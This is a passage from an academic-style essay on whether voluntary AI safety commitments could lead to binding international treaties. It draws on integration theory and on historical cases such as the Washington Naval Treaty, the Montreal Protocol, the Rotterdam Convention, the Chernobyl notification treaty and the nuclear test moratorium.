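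European votes give this some support. Hooghe and Marks counted 22 referendums on European reform in the 25 years before 2019, and governments lost 11 of them. Mainstream parties' average share of the vote in Western Europe's larger member states fell from 72.5 percent in the late 1990s to 54.5 percent in 2018.

Moravcsik replied that most of this changes little, because voters alter policy only when they have intense, concrete demands on an issue that can swing general elections, such as migration. When discontent is vague or symbolic, politicians respond with rhetoric and formal changes but keep the substance of policy the same. He called this "organized hypocrisy", and in 2018 he expected Britain to do the same with Brexit, formally leaving the EU while keeping most of its policies. That forecast was largely wrong. Britain left both the single market and the customs union, and only Northern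 Ireland still follows the EU's rules on goods. However, Hodson (2019) points out that EU integration has intensified since the Maastricht Treaty, which weakens the claim that public opposition constrains it.

Whether mass politics would block international AI rules depends on how well the subject meets four conditions that Hooghe and Marks give for identity to matter. The economic effects must be hard to see, the effects on the community must be easy to see, the debate must take place in public, and mass organisations rather than specialised interest groups must lead it.

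A rule about how to test models for dangerous capabilities meets the first condition but hardly any of the others. Few voters will see an evaluation standard as a threat to their nation, and mostly specialists argue about it. But an opponent could easily present foreign inspectors in an American or Chinese data centre as a loss of sovereignty to a rival. So postfunctionalism suggests that politicisation would do most damage to the parts of an agreement that delegate authority.

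Moravcsik's hypothesis implies that general unease about AI will produce declarations, while a concrete grievance that changes how people vote, such as lost jobs or a deadly accident, could produce law. But voters who want protection from AI have no particular reason to want it from a treaty, and a national law may satisfy them.

### Leicht's case against preventive governance

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, reaches a similar conclusion about incentives without relying on the European literature. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, he argues that binding international arrangements made before powerful AI arrives are nearly impossible, however well designed. He thinks the major powers lack a shared interest in agreement, whereas many proposals assume they have one and lack only the right scheme.

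He argues that the United States wants almost nothing from other countries on AI regulation, because it could restrict its developers through its own institutions. It does want things like factories, military bases and help with export controls from its allies, but these give it no reason to bind itself on AI. A Chinese initiative without American support would also fail, because other countries would fear losing access to American chips and models. Middle powers have little to bargain with, and the leading powers may suspect them of using safety talks to catch up.

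Verification makes any deal harder for governments to accept. Inspectors might need access to model weights, training processes or chip locations, all of which governments increasingly treat as secrets. Past agreements on civilian technology mostly avoided this problem. Leicht accepts that technical verification methods have improved, but he thinks this does not make rivals any more willing to give each other access.

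Governments also disagree about how important AI is, and they will change their minds during any negotiation. When a draft US rule on chip exports sorted countries into three tiers, those in the worse tiers protested remarkably little, which Leicht takes as a sign that their diplomats had not grasped what was at stake. His example of shifting priorities is the EU's AI Act, which began as technical consumer regulation. When AI became a matter for heads of government, they reopened compromises that specialists had already settled. This could happen several times in a treaty negotiation that takes years.

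This last argument is also a problem for intergovernmentalism. Moravcsik and Schimmelfennig say that their theory works best where preferences are intense and certain, as with farm prices, and worst where people are unsure what causes what. Beliefs and ideology then have more influence, and outcomes vary more. Frontier AI is plainly an uncertain case. Developers may know what they want, but governments do not yet agree on how dangerous the technology is. If governments have no settled preferences, we can't be very confident in forecasts based on those preferences, including pessimistic ones.

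Leicht may also be too quick to treat a lack of agreement as a lack of shared interest. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that states with lighter regulation could gain an advantage, which might lead each to regulate less than it would like. A common standard could then benefit everyone. In Moravcsik's terms, states in this position want an agreement but fear that the others will cheat. Agreement would then depend mainly on whether they can check on one another without too great a burden. Washington and Beijing have begun to discuss AI since Leicht wrote in 2025, so some interest evidently exists.

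### The Washington Naval Treaty

Leicht's main historical example is the naval race that continued after the First World War. He argues that the reasons for ending it were clear well before 1922, but that it ended only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* describes similar reasons in Japan, where moderates feared the burden on the economy and the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that limits would also shrink the American fleet that threatened Japan in the Pacific.

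The delegates took three months to reach an agreement. The U.S. Navy's history describes the resulting Five-Power Treaty, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy accepted a tonnage ratio for battleships and battlecruisers, set at 5:5:3 for the first three. The states accepted a binding and precise limit on their most important weapons soon after going without an agreement had become worse for all of them. None of these accounts mentions a voluntary pledge that prepared the way.

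Leicht leaves out the voters, whose demand for an international agreement did much to bring about the Washington Conference. In 1921 Senator William Borah of Idaho proposed that Congress ask the president to invite Britain and Japan to talks on cutting naval spending. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, the resolution was popular with the public, and Congress passed it overwhelmingly, which forced President Harding to act.

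Borah had also led resistance to American membership of the League of Nations. He opposed a common body with a claim on American policy but welcomed a deal under which rivals would give up ships at the same time. The Five-Power Treaty suited both attitudes because it limited rival navies without creating an international authority to supervise them. An AI treaty might attract the same kind of support if it set equal limits on rivals and left each government to watch the others. But a training run is much easier to hide than a battleship, which is large and takes years to build in a known shipyard. An AI treaty would therefore probably need more intrusive checks, which are the part most likely to provoke nationalist opposition.

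Leicht expects any serious AI agreement to be narrow and to follow a shock, such as an AI-assisted attack or a race that has become too costly. His preferred model is the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which addressed one danger from one country and won Chinese and Russian support, though the deal did not last. Leaders would draw up such agreements in a hurry, so he wants specialists to prepare modest measures in advance.

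This view suggests a more limited role for voluntary commitments than their supporters usually have in mind. The commitments would not create the pressure for a treaty, but leaders in a crisis could turn to standards that companies already follow and officials already understand. A pledge's wording might then end up in a binding text even if the pledge did nothing to bring about the negotiation.

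### The reply that preferences change

Neofunctionalists object that intergovernmentalists take each government's wishes as given and start their analysis too late. In Hooghe and Marks's summary of the neofunctionalist view, officials and interest groups learn from cooperation, and this changes what they want as well as how they pursue it. Businesses that have invested under the common rules also press their governments to keep those rules.

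The strongest example is the European Court of Justice, whose rulings in the 1960s and 1970s strengthened national courts and private litigants. Governments did not want this at first, but they came to accept institutions that the court had helped shape.

Moravcsik and Schimmelfennig accept the example but deny that it is typical. They argue that governments create institutions because they cannot foresee every problem, so governments expect some surprises. They also find that countries' preferences on European issues have been fairly stable for decades. In the 1990s the political scientist Paul Pierson expected a modest EU agreement on social policy to have large unintended consequences, but those consequences did not follow.

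The worked example shows why this dispute is hard to settle by looking at outcomes. Suppose that joint testing persuades A's officials that frontier models are more dangerous than they thought, and A's ideal strictness rises from 2 to 3. The status quo is now 3 points away, so A accepts anything up to 6, and Nash bargaining again gives a deal at 4. Both results are the same as when failure became 2 points worse. An observer who saw only the treaty could not tell whether A had learned something or had come under pressure.

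Learning seems more likely to matter for AI than it did for farming. French farmers in 1960 knew what they wanted, and shared research would not have changed that. Governments are much less sure what to think about frontier AI, so evidence from joint tests could still change their minds. But learning can lead a state to want looser rules as easily as stricter ones, for example if the tests find few dangers or if officials realize how much their country would gain from a lead in AI.

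### Rival predictions for AI

Spillover theory and intergovernmentalism lead to different expectations about the same events.

| Question | If spillover is at work | If governments control the process |
|---|---|---|
| How strict are common rules? | Over time they go beyond what the least willing major power would first have accepted | They stay within what that power accepts, or it stays out |
| What do AI safety institutes do? | They gain tasks and powers because their work requires them | They do what their own governments allow, and lose tasks when governments change course |
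| When do rules tighten? | After a shared body fails for lack of authority | After having no agreement becomes more costly, even if no shared body exists |
| What happens if a major power loses interest? | Its own firms and officials resist leaving | It leaves or cuts back at little cost |

The least willing major power here means the least willing state whose absence would make the rule pointless. For a limit on frontier development, that is the United States or China, whichever wants the weaker limit at the time. The number of signatures on a declaration is therefore poor evidence either way. A text that everyone signs may be weak enough for the most reluctant state to accept, and a strict text does not bind the main developers if their governments don't sign it.

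The prediction about safety institutes is easier to check. Leicht reports that the US government almost closed its own institute by accident, which suggests the institute had little independent standing. One case does not prove much about such bodies in general. It would count against intergovernmentalism if an institute used its findings to win a power that its government had originally refused, and kept that power after a change of government.

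Intergovernmentalism can be accused of circular reasoning here. Its supporters can explain any treaty by saying that the cost of having no agreement must have risen, and any failure by saying that it had not. Hooghe and Marks make a related complaint about Moravcsik's later work, which they think stretches the theory to cover every contingency. Researchers can avoid this problem by estimating the costs before the result is known, from what governments spend on the race, the damage from AI incidents and the penalties that partners threaten. If a major power accepted a strict rule when none of these had gone up, and its officials had changed their minds through years of joint testing, neofunctionalism would be the better explanation.

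## The view that states choose soft law as a stage

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who helped write *The Concept of Legalization*, argue that governments often choose to sign non-binding texts because they don't yet know enough, even about what they want, to bind themselves. A government may accept binding rules later if it likes what it learns.

Abbott and Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), compare the advantages and drawbacks of each form. Hard law makes a promise more credible because breaking it has worse consequences, and courts or other bodies can fill gaps in the text. States therefore tend to use it where cooperation would bring large benefits and cheating would do a lot of damage. But governments bargain longer and harder over a text that will bind them, lose some control over their own policy, and find the result difficult to change. Soft law reduces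 all of these drawbacks but makes for a weaker promise. It becomes more attractive when there are many parties, the facts are unclear, ratification at home would be difficult, the subject is politically charged, or the gains would be very uneven. Most of these conditions hold for frontier AI.

### Three uncertainties and three paths

*Pathways to international cooperation* (2004), a later chapter by the same two scholars, builds on this comparison to explain how cooperation changes over time. States sometimes jump from little cooperation to a great deal in a "big bang". More often they take intermediate steps, such as non-binding declarations, vague undertakings and agreements among a few countries. They go slowly because they are uncertain about the problem, who their partners are, what those partners can do, and political reactions at home and abroad. A gradual process lets each state commit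 only as far as seems sensible at the time, and gives it chances to learn enough to go further.

A state might accept a voluntary commitment as a first stage even when it would refuse a binding rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would gain 10 from a binding limit on AI development if frontier models are dangerous and lose 14 if they are not, and that it thinks the two equally likely. On average it would lose 2 by signing now, so it refuses. Now suppose it can first join a voluntary testing scheme, at a loss of 1, that will show whether the models are dangerous. It can then sign only if they are, which gives it an average gain of half of 10, minus 1, or 4, so it joins the scheme.

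Abbott and Snidal describe three paths of this kind, each better suited to some uncertainties than to others.

States can deepen a treaty's content in stages. They sign a binding framework convention that requires little and add precise duties later, as they did to protect the ozone layer. They choose this path when they agree that the problem deserves a treaty but do not know how serious it is or what a remedy would cost. Members commit to meet and share research, so they already have a forum and a procedure when the evidence arrives.

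States can widen participation in stages, with a few making a demanding agreement and others joining over time. This suits states that are unsure about their partners, because founders can choose countries whose conduct they can predict, and outsiders can see how the agreement works before deciding whether to join. It works only if a small group can benefit without the rest, as the six members of the European Coal and Steel Community did. But a frontier AI agreement without the United States or China would be far less useful.

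States can strengthen the legal form of a commitment over time, first agreeing on norms without legal obligation and later making them binding. They choose this path when they know roughly what conduct they want but are unsure whether they can deliver it. A government can find out whether its industry, legislature and voters will tolerate a norm, and withdraw easily if they will not.

States can also combine the paths or take them in sequence. The AI summits have mostly followed the third path. The Council of Europe's AI convention is closer to the first, since it will bind its parties to general principles that they could make more precise later.

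### Hardening as a decision

Abbott and Snidal describe governments that deliberately limit their commitments and decide again at each step, unlike the governments in spillover theory. Their account is close to Moravcsik's in this respect, but Abbott and Snidal pay more attention to governments that do not yet know what their interests are.

The order of events should differ too. Spillover starts when a shared body fails because it lacks power. If hardening results from learning, new information should come first, perhaps from research or a trial period, even if the existing arrangement has worked well. Learning can also end the process. In the example above, the state leaves the scheme half the time, though it was still right to join.

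The theory is hard to refute because its supporters can describe even an old, ineffective declaration as an unfinished stage. A fairer test is to examine the text as states adopted it. If they meant it as a stage, they would probably have included a review date, a duty to report or a mandate to negotiate something stronger.

Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, accept that soft law sometimes leads to hard law, but only where powerful states have little disagreement over how benefits and burdens are divided. Lawyers usually model cooperation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides want the same deal but each fears the other will cheat, so monitoring helps a good deal. In other cases both sides want an agreement but each prefers its own version, and better monitoring does not settle whose version to adopt. States may then write new soft law to weaken a binding rule they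 dislike, or take the subject to a friendlier forum. Their main example is the US–EU dispute over genetically modified foods, in which each side used legal texts to counter the other's influence.

### Soft law for good

Abbott and Snidal do not think that soft law is always a stage, and wrote in 2000 that it is often "preferable on its own terms". Guzman and Meyer try to explain why in *International Soft Law* (2010). They find it odd that states routinely negotiate a text at length, sign it and then declare that it does not bind them. General Motors would be unlikely to treat a contract with a major supplier this way.

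They reject the common explanation that states choose soft law because they are cautious and want an easy way out. A soft agreement gives a state's partners the same way out, so it may not reduce the state's risk. They also doubt that ratification problems explain much. Most governments face no serious legislative check on treaties, and even an American president can sometimes avoid the two-thirds Senate vote by using an agreement that needs a simple majority in both houses, or no vote at all. If they are right, uncertainty about reactions at home is a weaker reason for soft law than it seems, though a president who avoids the Senate may still face angry voters.

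Guzman and Meyer offer four explanations of their own.

1. **Coordination.** Sometimes states only need to settle on a common rule, and once they have one, nobody gains by departing from it. A non-binding text will do. Common formats for reporting AI test results might work like this.
2. **Loss avoidance.** When a company breaks a contract and pays damages, the other side receives the money. When a state breaks a treaty, it loses reputation or suffers retaliation, and its partner gains nothing to match. Hard law deters more breaches but makes each one more expensive for the parties taken together.
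3. **Delegation.** A state may break a rule to exploit its partners, or to push them into replacing a rule that has become outdated. Soft law makes both cheaper. States should prefer it when they expect the useful departures to outweigh the selfish ones.
4. **International common law.** Courts and international organisations issue interpretations of binding rules that do not themselves bind other states but still change what everyone expects. Cooperative states can use this to develop rules without getting every state's consent.

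Invented numbers can illustrate the second explanation. Suppose a breach does 8 units of joint harm to the parties, and the resulting penalties add 2 units under soft law or 10 under hard law. If hard law reduces the chance of a breach from 30 to 20 percent, the expected loss is 3.0 under soft law and 3.6 under hard law, so the parties should keep soft law. If hard law reduces the chance to 10 percent, its expected loss is only 1.8, so they should choose hard law. An AI rule with vague thresholds would probably produce many disputed breaches that no penalty could have prevented, which is a reason to keep it as soft law until the thresholds are clear.

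The third explanation also fits AI quite well, since a rule written for this year's models may be useless in two years. But soft law of this kind favours whichever state can depart from a rule and expect the others to follow, and for frontier AI that would usually be the United States. The fourth explanation applies only where there is a binding rule to interpret, so it can't explain much about AI until a treaty exists.

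### Compliance and depth

Supporters of voluntary commitments often point out that states and companies mostly keep them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explain why this may mean very little in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* They were answering scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had found that states usually comply with treaties without much enforcement, and who thought most breaches should be handled through consultation and technical help.

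Downs and his colleagues imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to the music budget have done harm. She goes to concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and in a district that made no cuts. Both sets of orchestras make about the same small number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose which treaties they sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

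The important feature of an agreement is therefore its depth, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In a model of two countries with tariffs of 100 percent, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as the agreed cuts get larger. If the punishment for cheating is a return to high tariffs, two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5 percent, but even permanent punishment cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 percent.

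The history of arms control gives the argument some support. President Carter signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union in 1979 but gave up on ratification after the Soviets invaded Afghanistan. As Guzman and Meyer recount, President Reagan then announced that the United States would abide by the treaty voluntarily as long as the Soviet Union did, and both sides applied its rules for several years. According to Downs and colleagues, however, the treaty left room for a 50 to 70 percent increase in nuclear weapons, so complying with it demanded less of the two rivals than it might seem.

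The Five-Power Treaty of 1922 required much more, and its members broke it repeatedly. The United States built two aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. So making a deep agreement binding did not secure compliance either. In trade, by contrast, states strengthened enforcement as their commitments grew. A country that lost a case could block the ruling against it until the World Trade Organization removed this veto.

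The same reasoning applies to AI companies. A developer that already planned to publish a safety framework gave up nothing by promising at Seoul to publish one. To judge what a pledge achieved, researchers need to estimate what the company would have done without it, which they cannot do by counting kept promises.

Abbott and Snidal's theory suggests a reply to Downs and his colleagues, who judge an agreement by what it requires. A staged process also depends on what its members learn, and even a shallow agreement can produce measurements, trained staff and a habit of reporting. *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance* describes arrangements that rely on monitoring, peer review and constant revision, and finds that they arise where people are deeply uncertain about cause and effect. One of its examples is the effort to stop tuna fishing from killing dolphins.

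This reply is sound but incomplete. Downs and his colleagues themselves accept that cooperation may begin with agreements that need little enforcement, and they think that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. But information does not always lead to stronger commitments. The Mediterranean Plan against marine pollution is a well-known example of scientists' influence on diplomacy, yet its members reached consensus by leaving out any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution kept rising.

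A state that keeps an easy promise gives its partners little reason to think it would keep a hard one. Members of shallow agreements can therefore learn a lot about the problem while remaining nearly as uncertain about each other as before.

### What AI testing and reporting could settle

Voluntary testing and reporting could reduce some of the uncertainties that keep governments from binding themselves on AI, but they would leave important gaps.

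| What a government does not know | What testing and reporting could show | What would stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the models are | Whether a given model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon under set conditions | Whether a better tester would have found more, and what the next model will do |
| What a rule would cost | How much time and staff the tests take | The cost of limits that no company has accepted, such as a halt to development |
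| Whether its partners are competent | Whether their institutes have skilled testers and can keep secrets | Whether they will still fund the work after an election |
| How companies and voters will react | Which duties companies accept without protest | How they would react to a duty that cost them their lead |
| What a rival intends | What the rival chooses to disclose | Secret models, military uses and the plans of future leaders |

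Testing is most useful for the first row, but even there its usefulness depends on who takes part. Developers that volunteer are probably more careful than those that do not, so their results may make the industry look safer than it is. Reporting has the same weakness, and companies also choose what to report.

The last row differs from the others because a rival has reasons to hide its intentions and can change them later. The earlier example assumed that the only unknown was whether the models were dangerous. Suppose instead that the limit is worth 10 if the models are dangerous and the rival also keeps to it, and −14 otherwise. If tests correctly show that the models are dangerous but the state thinks the rival is equally likely to comply or cheat, signing is again worth −2, so the state still won't sign. It will sign only if it thinks the chance of compliance is above 14 in 24, or about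 58 percent.

Governments can avoid some of this by choosing rules that others can check without guessing at intentions. From 1954, for example, governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone could see them do it, and discharges ran at several times the legal limit or more. From 1978 they instead required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Inspectors could check for the tanks in port and detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. Voluntary AI testing covers only the models that a developer hands over, so it is more like the discharge limits. A rule on something outsiders can inspect, such as the equipment in large data centres, would be closer to the ballast tank requirement, but it would need the kind of access that rival governments have been least willing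 to give.

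## Voluntary regimes that became binding

Governments have followed weak or voluntary agreements with strict treaties on ozone, hazardous chemicals, nuclear accidents and nuclear tests. Because all four cases ended in a strict treaty, they cannot show how often such agreements lead to one, but they do show what the early agreements contributed and what else was needed.

### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes the slow start of the diplomacy. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and talks under the UN Environment Programme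 (UNEP) began in 1981. The United States wanted other countries to restrict uses too, starting with spray cans, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. European producers had spare capacity, so each side was proposing a rule that would require little change at home.

The governments had not settled this when they met in Vienna in March 1985, so they adopted a framework convention with no limits on CFCs. Its parties promise to take "appropriate measures" against harm to the ozone layer, within their means, and to share research. They must control an activity only "should it be found" to do harm, and the convention assigns no one to make that finding. The Vienna Convention was hard law in form but extremely imprecise. According to the WTO, it did not enter into force until September 1988, a year after governments signed the much stricter treaty that followed it.

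The same conference also passed a non-binding resolution, which turned out to be more useful. In it, the governments asked UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, to restart talks on a protocol, a further treaty under the convention, and authorised him to call a diplomatic conference "if possible in 1987". They also agreed to study the costs and effects of different controls together (UNEP, *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act*, 1985). European industry opposed the resolution, and Tolba gathered support for it from developing countries. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), an essay that draws on a book by the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, calls the resolution the springboard for the later protocol.

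Two months after Vienna, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica in early spring was about 40 percent below its 1960s level. The "ozone hole" alarmed the public, but Benedick recalled in Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), that most scientists treated it as an anomaly during the negotiations because their models had not predicted it and it might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes.

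The decisive change in 1986 came from American industry. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had pledged in 1975 to stop making the chemicals if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. As with the thresholds in today's frontier AI safety frameworks, the company itself decided when the evidence was good enough. For the next decade it argued that regulators should wait for more research. Then, in a statement of September 1986, DuPont supported a protocol to limit emissions worldwide, although it still saw no immediate danger at current levels. It said substitutes could be on sale in large volumes within about five years, given the right incentives.

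*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) attributes the change mostly to DuPont's commercial position. The fall in American demand for spray cans had left producers with too much capacity, and CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. American producers had also lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of the ban, while their European competitors went on selling CFCs for spray cans. DuPont had identified substitutes in the 1970s, but they would cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so customers would not buy them while CFCs were available. A worldwide limit would create a market for the substitutes. Buyers could accept the higher price because the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or an air conditioner.

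The substitutes appealed to DuPont partly because they were expensive. The company also expected strict American regulation if it did nothing, and it preferred a treaty that also covered European firms. Neofunctionalists predict that firms will lobby for common rules, and here they did, but because one country had already passed a law and was threatening to pass another.

Benedick gives more of the credit to science. He thinks governments with such different positions could not have agreed without a common body of data, and he points to an assessment of the stratosphere that about 150 scientists from several countries produced in the mid-1980s. The two accounts are fairly compatible, since DuPont's own scientists used similar models and assumptions in 1986 when they concluded that continued growth in CFC production would significantly deplete ozone.

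In September 1987, 24 states signed the Montreal Protocol. UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987) required each party to freeze its consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then reduce it to 80 percent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 percent from July 1998. Similar limits applied to production. Developing countries that used little had ten more years to comply. American environmental officials had said that only an immediate cut of 85 percent would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere, while European industry wanted a cap that left room for growth. The agreed cut therefore went well beyond what European industry wanted.

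The protocol also discouraged countries from staying out by restricting their trade with parties. Parties had to ban imports of CFCs from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force, and later imports of products that contained them. The protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 a country could no longer subtract its exports to non-parties. If a country makes 100 units, imports none and sells 30 to a non-party, its consumption counts as 70 under the old rule and 100 under the new one, so the sale uses up some of its own allowance. The OECD explains this as a way to make exporting countries persuade their customers to join.

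Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, explains why such rules matter. A treaty of this kind has to attract members, make them comply and require a lot of them, and it is easy to design one that does only one or two of these. Governments used the same two stages for climate change as for ozone. Nearly every country joined the climate framework convention, and all members complied, because it did not require them to cut emissions. But the Kyoto Protocol that followed did not penalize countries for staying out, and the United States stayed out. So the two-stage design alone cannot explain the success on ozone.

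Intergovernmentalism explains the 1987 Montreal Protocol best. European governments followed their producers' aims so closely that Benedick's team once found an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC maker. American industry stayed out of a late attempt by Reagan administration officials to weaken the US position, and Reagan himself chose strong controls. However, the Vienna stage and UNEP had already provided a working group, a date and shared data when DuPont changed its mind, and Tolba's lobbying is close to what Haas expected from the staff of a common body.

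Abbott and Snidal's account fits the years after 1987 better than the years before. Governments bound themselves while the science was still unsettled, but if learning had led to the protocol, firm evidence should have come first. About two weeks after the signing, an expedition to Antarctica reported high levels of chlorine in the ozone hole. In March 1988 an international panel concluded that CFCs were to blame and that ozone had already declined over much of the northern hemisphere.

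The negotiators had prepared for such news by including a way to tighten the limits on listed chemicals. Under the protocol, this takes a two-thirds majority of parties that accounts for at least half of the parties' total consumption, and the new limits bind all parties, including those that voted against them. In practice the parties decided by consensus. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 developed countries moved their deadline up to the end of 1995.

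Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, finds that the pace of these revisions also depended on what companies could make. The British firm ICI moved quickly to chlorine-free substitutes, while DuPont and others also invested in transitional chemicals that still did some harm to ozone. By the early 1990s most European governments wanted to phase out the transitional chemicals early and the United States was more cautious, nearly a reversal of their earlier positions. Better science gave governments a reason to tighten the protocol, but their companies' investments influenced how far each wanted to go.

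### Hazardous chemicals

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Hough says the disaster inspired a voluntary code of conduct on pesticides that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) introduced soon afterwards. UNEP published similar guidelines for industrial chemicals in 1987. Both bodies were worried about the export of dangerous chemicals, some of them banned in the exporting country, to countries that lacked the staff to assess them.

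In 1989 the two organisations added a procedure called prior informed consent, which was voluntary at first. When governments ban or severely restrict a chemical to protect health or the environment, they report this to a joint office. The office sends the evidence to other governments, which decide whether to accept imports, and exporting countries are expected to make their companies comply with those decisions. According to the FAO, the two organisations ran the procedure jointly from 1992.

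The move to a treaty was more orderly than the ozone talks. According to Environment Canada, governments at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro called for a legally binding version of the procedure by 2000. The FAO's council authorised negotiations in 1994 and UNEP's did so in 1995. Talks ran from March 1996 to March 1998, and governments adopted the Rotterdam Convention that September. They also passed a resolution under which they ran the procedure voluntarily, in line with the new text, until the convention took effect.

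According to the Rotterdam Convention's website, the treaty entered into force in February 2004 and the voluntary procedure ended in February 2006. During this interim stage, governments followed a signed treaty as a voluntary scheme for more than five years. Soft law can cover the wait for ratification as well as the period before negotiations, where advocates of AI treaties usually picture it.

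The voluntary stage supplied nearly everything except the legal obligation. Governments already had a tested procedure, a list of chemicals, national offices experienced in answering requests, and experienced staff. Hough describes the convention as giving binding force to one article of the FAO code. The heads of UNEP and the FAO jointly provide the treaty's secretariat, much as their staff had run the voluntary scheme.

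Abbott and Snidal's third path, in which states first agree on a norm and later make it binding, explains this case best. Governments already knew in 1989 what conduct they wanted, and the years of practice showed that they could manage the paperwork and that trade would continue. The European Community had made the procedure compulsory for its own exporters in 1992, so its members gave up little by accepting the same duty in a treaty. No disaster in the 1990s forced the change.

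The spillover explanation also has some support. Environment Canada writes that officials at Rio saw a need for mandatory controls. This suggests the moderate dissatisfaction that Schmitter thought could lead members to give a scheme more authority. The joint staff then gained a larger and more secure job, as Haas would have predicted, although governments made the decision to negotiate.

Intergovernmentalism explains the limits of the convention, which is binding but has no power over governments that object. It obliges countries to share information, decide on imports and respect each other's decisions, but it does not ban any chemical. This places little burden on exporters, so the convention is shallow by the standard of Downs and his colleagues. The United States, which has one of the world's largest chemical industries, signed in 1998 but never became a party. Adding a chemical to the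 list requires consensus, and from 2006 a small group of governments repeatedly used this rule to keep chrysotile asbestos off the list.

### Nuclear accidents

In January 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published voluntary guidelines on what governments should tell each other if radioactive material might cross a border. They covered which events to report, what information to include and how neighbouring countries could plan together. The IAEA had published similar voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance a year earlier.

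On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not warn other countries. On 28 April workers at the Forsmark power station in Sweden detected radioactivity that had not come from their own plant. The Soviet government admitted the accident that evening, after Swedish diplomats had asked about it.

Governments then moved quickly. On 5 May the leaders of the G7, meeting in Tokyo, called for an international convention on reporting nuclear accidents. On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, used a televised speech to propose a system of prompt warning. Experts from more than sixty countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and drafted two treaties, one on early notification and one on assistance. Both opened for signature on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The notification treaty entered into force a month later.

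A state where an accident happens must now notify "forthwith" any states that may be physically affected, directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, location and nature of the accident, followed by technical data such as the amount and make-up of the release. This duty applies if the release may cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state. The treaty does not define that phrase, and the state that had the accident is the first to judge whether the release meets it.

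The Convention on Early Notification has a binding reporting rule for accidents at power stations and other civilian and military nuclear facilities. Under a separate article, parties only "may" report accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five recognised nuclear powers have promised to do so. Hoffmann would have expected governments to draw the line roughly there, between facilities and weapons.

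The experts could finish in four weeks because they were building on the IAEA's guidelines. They already had the main categories of information, a working idea of when a release mattered to a neighbour, and an agency that could receive and pass on the reports. Governments had shown no urgency about making the guidelines binding in the fifteen months before Chernobyl. The accident showed them the harm of having no agreement, though it did not change the guidelines' content. Neighbouring governments had learned from a Swedish power station that their own people were in danger, and the Soviet Union had badly damaged its reputation by saying nothing.

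Intergovernmentalism therefore explains this case best, and the 1985 guidelines closely match the groundwork that Leicht recommends for AI. A common format for reporting AI incidents could be similarly useful, even if governments ignored it for years.

The crisis did not produce strict rules on everything. Governments agreed within months to report accidents, which requires little of a country unless it has one. But they did not adopt a treaty on the safety of nuclear power stations until 1994, and that treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, relies mainly on general duties and on reports that the parties review together.

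### Nuclear tests

A voluntary commitment to stop nuclear testing failed before countries agreed to a treaty limiting tests. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread fallout over a Japanese fishing boat and inhabited islands, and public opposition to testing grew in many countries. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop if others did. The United States and Britain were about to begin their own series and tested until the autumn.

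That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to assess whether a test ban could be verified. They concluded that a network of about 170 control posts on land and ten ships could detect most explosions down to about five kilotons. Talks on a treaty opened on 31 October 1958, and from early November none of the three powers tested. Each had only stated that it would hold back while the others did, and they had signed nothing.

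The arrangement began to weaken well before it ended. New American data from underground tests suggested that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts in Geneva had thought. Washington therefore wanted more inspections, which Moscow regarded as spying. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to test again, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had not promised to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

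At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and did so on 1 September. Over the next two months it carried out dozens of tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, of about 50 megatons. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists must have been working on it while the talks continued. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet test and atmospheric tests the following April. In March 1962 President Kennedy vowed never again to offer "an uninspected moratorium".

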